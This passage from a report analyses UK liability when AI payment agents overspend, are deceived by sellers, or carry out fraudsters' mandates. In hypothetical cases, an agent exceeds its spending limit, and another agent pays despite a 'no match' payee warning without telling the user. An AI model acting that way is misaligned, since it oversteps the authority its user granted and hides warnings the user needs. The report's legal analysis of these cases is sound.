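| A seller deceives the agent, which stays within its mandate | Yes | Unsettled | Good chance of a refund if the goods never arrive, otherwise unsettled |
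| A fraudster deceives the user into signing a mandate | Yes, until the user withdraws consent | Probably covered by the reimbursement requirement | Depends mainly on whether the goods arrive |
| A fraudster deceives the user into approving one payment | Yes | Covered by the reimbursement requirement, if the user is eligible | Depends mainly on whether the goods arrive |

### When the agent exceeds its mandate

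Suppose the workshop's owner tells an agent to spend no more than £400 on a dust extractor, and it spends £500. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The owner consented to neither, so the bank should refund the whole £500. The owner then has to settle with the seller.

The payer must give consent in the form agreed with their payment service provider. If the owner's limit on the agent is in a signed mandate that reaches the bank, the bank can see that the agent broke it. If the owner typed the limit into a chat and gave the agent a card number, the bank saw only an ordinary card payment. It could argue that using the card was the agreed form of consent, whatever the owner had told the agent. *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, a report by the Payments Association, a trade body,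 describes an agent that spends £2,000 when the user asked it only to research options. According to the report, UK law has not settled who pays.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, raised the underlying problem in a speech in July 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *'High' priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026). A human agent who exceeds their instructions normally becomes responsible for the result. Software has no legal personality, so it may be only a tool, and the user would then be responsible for everything it does. On that view, the £500 payment is the owner's mistake, as if they had clicked on the wrong machine.

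A bank may also argue that giving an agent a password was grossly negligent. A grossly negligent payer normally bears the full loss from an unauthorised payment, but the Payment Services Regulations 2017 make an exception for distance contracts, which cover most online consumer purchases. A consumer whose agent makes an unauthorised purchase from an online shop therefore owes nothing unless they acted fraudulently. The workshop's owner does not have this protection because the purchase is for a business.

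The agent's supplier may have to pay if it is a payment initiation service provider, a regulated firm that starts transfers from a customer's bank account. Such a firm must not change the amount or payee that the customer gave it. Under the regulations, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. This rule would not normally cover a company whose agent only types a card number into a shop's website.

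The Consumer Credit Act 1974 sets a separate test for credit cards. The cardholder is not liable when another person uses the card, unless that person is acting as the cardholder's agent or the law treats them as one. Software isn't a person, and it may not be an "agent" in the legal sense, so neither part of the test fits an AI agent well.

### When a seller deceives the agent

Now suppose the limit is £600, and a seller's false statement makes the agent choose the £500 machine over a suitable one at £350. The payment is within the mandate, so the owner has authorised it.

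If someone authorises a card payment without specifying the exact amount, and it comes to more than they could reasonably have expected, they can reclaim all of it within eight weeks. This right appears to fit open mandates, which may set only a maximum, but a person who signed a £600 limit will struggle to show that £500 was unexpected. The bank could also point to the closed mandate, which states the exact amount. The agent signed that mandate with its own key, and it is unclear whether the law would treat its signature as the user's authorisation.

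If a fraudulent seller takes a bank transfer and delivers nothing, the victim would normally look to the reimbursement requirement. But in this case only the agent read the seller's lie, so a bank could argue that nobody deceived the customer. It would be odd if customers lost their protection by delegating a purchase, since the fraud and the loss are the same either way. The Financial Ombudsman Service may well treat a lie to the agent as a lie to its user, although the requirement was written for human victims.

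Card payments are simpler when the goods never arrive. The cardholder can ask for a chargeback, in which the bank reverses the payment under the card network's rules, and it shouldn't matter whether a person or an agent chose the shop. The £500 dust extractor is a harder case because it arrived and works, and the lie was about the cheaper machine.

A consumer who paid by credit card could try a claim under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, which makes the card issuer liable for a seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. The consumer might seek the £150 difference in price, but would have to show that a false statement read only by software was a misrepresentation to them. The claim can also fail if the consumer paid an intermediary, which then paid the shop. Sending the machine back is often the best remedy, since consumers can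 usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason.

The seller remains responsible for the lie. The Payments Association notes that the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law in the UK, considers that existing law applies to purchases by AI agents. However, the law is of little help to the buyer if the seller has disappeared.

### When a fraudster deceives the user

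In case C, the owner believes the email about the builder's new account. Suppose they sign an open mandate that lets the agent pay that account £2,000 a month for four months. Consent can cover a series of payments, so each one is authorised. The lie doesn't undo the consent, as *Philipp v Barclays* established for ordinary transfers.

The payer can withdraw consent to a series of payments at any time, and later payments are then unauthorised. Suppose the owner discovers the fraud after two payments and tells the bank, but a third goes out the next month anyway. The bank must refund that £2,000 in full. For the first two payments, the owner has to claim under the reimbursement requirement and gets £3,900 of the £4,000 if the bank deducts the £100 excess. The signature on the mandate is valid for all three payments, so a verifier that checks only the signature and the expiry date would accept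 the third even though the owner has withdrawn consent.

The reimbursement requirement probably covers this fraud even though the customer signed a mandate and not each transfer, because the fraudster deceived the customer about who would get the money. Warnings are a bigger problem, because a customer who ignores a specific one can lose the refund. If a payee-name check returns "no match" to the agent, and the agent makes the payment without telling anyone, the customer hasn't ignored anything. The bank will reply that it warned whoever was making the payment. It could avoid this argument by sending serious warnings directly to the customer.

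If the fraudster gets the owner to approve a single £8,000 payment, the agent makes little legal difference. The owner saw the account number and agreed to pay it, so an eligible firm gets the same refund as it would have without an agent. In Case B, however, the payment is unauthorised because the owner never agreed to it, even though it was signed with the key.

### What a signed mandate proves in a dispute

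Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, when a customer denies authorising a payment, the payment service provider must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. A record that someone used a payment instrument is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A user can therefore still argue in court that they didn't agree to what their key signed, even though AP2's documentation calls the audit trail for its signed mandates "non-repudiable".

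The mandate can be the user's best evidence. If it is for £400 and the receipt is for £500, the user can prove that the agent exceeded its authority without having to prove what they typed in a chat. But in case B the mandate counts against an honest owner. In case C the payment was legally authorised, and the mandate makes that plain.

A deceived user can therefore damage their case by telling the bank they never authorised the payment, because the bank can produce the signature. The reimbursement requirement applies to authorised payments, so the owner in case C should admit approving the payment and explain the deception. If the mandate names Harris Building Ltd as the payee and the account belongs to someone else, it supports the owner's claim that they meant to pay the builder. A mandate that contains only an account number doesn't show who they meant to pay.

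The mandate usually doesn't record the lie that led to the payment. The law firm Ashfords, in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), recommends keeping a much fuller record, including the information the agent relied on, the warnings it encountered and why it did or didn't ask for confirmation. In the dust extractor dispute, the most useful item would be a copy of the seller's page as the agent read it, since the seller can change the page later.

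### Verifiable Intent and the card networks' promises

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent partly to provide evidence for disputes. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, explains that it links the cardholder's identity, their instructions to the agent, and the agent's dealings with the merchant in one tamper-resistant record. Each party sees only the parts it needs. If the user was present, the record confirms that they approved the cart. If they were absent, the merchant can use it to decide whether to ask for confirmation. Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent* (version 0.1), describes the record as evidence that the agent acted within the scope a human delegated.

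When an agent may have exceeded its mandate, a court or bank needs a record of whether it kept to its limits. When a seller has deceived the agent into a purchase within those limits, the same record correctly shows that the agent kept to them, which helps the seller. Payment companies are open about the advantage for merchants. An executive at Fiserv, quoted in Fourez's announcement, expects the system to "strengthen dispute outcomes" for them. Fourez says the record will help all parties resolve disputes quickly and fairly, but even a complete record can lead to an unfair result if the rules make the user liable for every purchase within the limits.

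Fourez offers users proof of authorization and "recourse", but no specific refund. American Express went further in April 2026, launching a protection for purchases that result from an agent's error, according to The Payments Association. It covers only eligible US cardholders who use registered agents. It could also fail to cover the dust extractor, because an agent that reasoned sensibly from a false listing may not have made an "error".

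The Payments Association describes no comparable cover from Visa, Mastercard or any company that supplies agents. Visa is testing a programme in the UK with Barclays, HSBC UK, Nationwide and Revolut that focuses on verifying agents and protecting card details. These measures should reduce unauthorised payments, but they don't determine who bears the loss when an authorised purchase goes wrong.

### What governments have said

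In March 2026 the FCA said in its *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) that it would consider whether regulation needs to change to support payments by AI agents. The Treasury's consultation opened on 14 July and, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026), closed on 6 October.

Question 15 is about how the regulations should adapt to agents, and its examples are the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for *unauthorised* payments. The payment is authorised in three of the four situations above, so a reform limited to those provisions could leave most of the difficult cases unchanged.

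Pinsent Masons reports that a separate Treasury plan on AI in financial services gives "high" priority to a framework for agent payments. The framework would assign accountability, verify agents' identities and set common technical standards. The Treasury wants industry to lead on the standards but is willing to legislate. The Payments Association expected the Treasury to respond on agent payments in the last quarter of 2026.

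In October, after the consultation closed, the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). On 24 November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms and technology companies. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that move money or start transactions, and that some of these products may need authorisation. Authorisation matters for refunds because the FCA has more power over firms it authorises.

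O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA has also said agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Limits alone don't protect against a false listing.

The EU's forthcoming Payment Services Regulation will treat a payment as unauthorised if a third party initiated it without the customer's consent. Bailey's question matters here because a tool is not a third party. The new refund for bank impersonation won't help customers when a seller deceives their agent, but the duty to suspend suspicious payments might. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) points out that neither British nor EU authentication rules explicitly provide for an agent that authenticates a payment. One workaround is to give the agent a token, limited in time and scope, that proves the user authenticated earlier.

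In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised transfers, but it excludes transfers made by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A bank could use this exclusion against a customer who gave an agent their login details, although it is unclear whether the software or its supplier counts as a "person". American bankers also worry that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026).

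### Who should bear the loss?

The Payments Association asked 100 senior finance and risk staff at UK online retailers who pays when an agent makes the £2,000 purchase nobody requested. The last column below applies a different test, based on what each party could have noticed in time.

| Who pays | Retailers who chose this | What they could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| It depends on circumstances and contracts | 24% | Varies |
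| Several parties share the loss | 21% | Varies |
| The AI provider | 18% | A payment that breaks the user's limits; a listing that other shops contradict |
| The PSP | 15% | A new or suspicious receiving account; a name that doesn't match |
| The user | 13% | An odd request, if the agent shows it to them |
| The merchant | 9% | Whether its own listing is true |

Few retailers chose the merchant. Large retailers were more likely than smaller ones to choose the AI provider (29% versus 12%). Surprisingly, 41% of all respondents felt very confident about the liability rules, even though they disagreed so much about what the rules require.

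Treating the agent as a tool implies that the user should bear the loss. This liability gives users a reason to choose agents carefully and set tight limits. But a user who was absent during the purchase could not have noticed the lie, and Ashfords argues that people will not trust agents if users bear the risk of every payment that was technically within the limits.

The AI provider is best placed to stop an agent from exceeding its mandate, because it can enforce the limits in ordinary code. It can often make the agent harder to fool with false listings too. Louck and colleagues found that some models resist them far better than others, so a provider that had to pay for mistakes would have room to improve. Ashfords warns that making providers responsible for every unexpected result could make useful automation uneconomic. Doing so would also be hard to justify in case C, where the provider's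 agent does what the owner asked and has no more information than the owner.

Banks and other PSPs are better placed to detect the fraud in case C because they can see the fraudster's account. They know much less about false listings. A dishonest seller knows the listing is false but has no intention of compensating the buyer. Marketplaces and the firms that process the seller's payments are more realistic sources of compensation, because they stay in business after the seller vanishes and may have received complaints from other buyers. An honest merchant may be able to prevent an excessive purchase by checking the mandate before shipping the goods.

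Ashfords favours dividing losses according to each party's safeguards and conduct, with contracts that settle the division in advance. That fits the evidence on detection, but a user shouldn't have to work out which of five firms was at fault. The user's PSP could refund the user first, then recover the money from whichever firm failed in a listed duty, such as enforcing a signed limit. This would combine the speed of the British refund rule with Singapore's fixed order of responsibility. Some losses would still occur without anyone breaching a duty, and the rule would have to assign those too.

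### Where the comparison with bank refunds breaks down

Freshfields suggests that regulators might extend the reimbursement requirement's approach to fraud involving agents. The best evidence that refunds changed banks' behaviour concerns checks on receiving accounts, which banks were able to improve. But if a false listing deceives an agent, the bank sees an ordinary payment to a shop. Making the bank refund the customer would give the AI provider no reason to build an agent that is harder to deceive, unless the bank could pass the cost on to the provider.

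Freshfields recommends that banks consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract. This might work for a large bank that chooses its own supplier. A small payment firm would have little bargaining power with a global AI company, and may have no contract with it if the customer chose the agent. The existing refund rule avoids this problem because both PSPs belong to the same payment system and a regulator can order them to split the loss. An agent's supplier may be abroad and outside that regulator's powers.

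Refund schemes also depend on victims knowing that they are victims, and the dust extractor's owner may not know. If the owner found out and the reimbursement requirement applied, they would get back £50 of the £150 they overpaid, after the £100 excess.

Losses from agents can also occur all at once. A bank can insure its customers against fraud fairly cheaply if few of them lose money in any one month. But if 100,000 people use the same agent and one false sentence costs each of them £150, the total loss is £15 million, which the cap of £85,000 a claim would not reduce.
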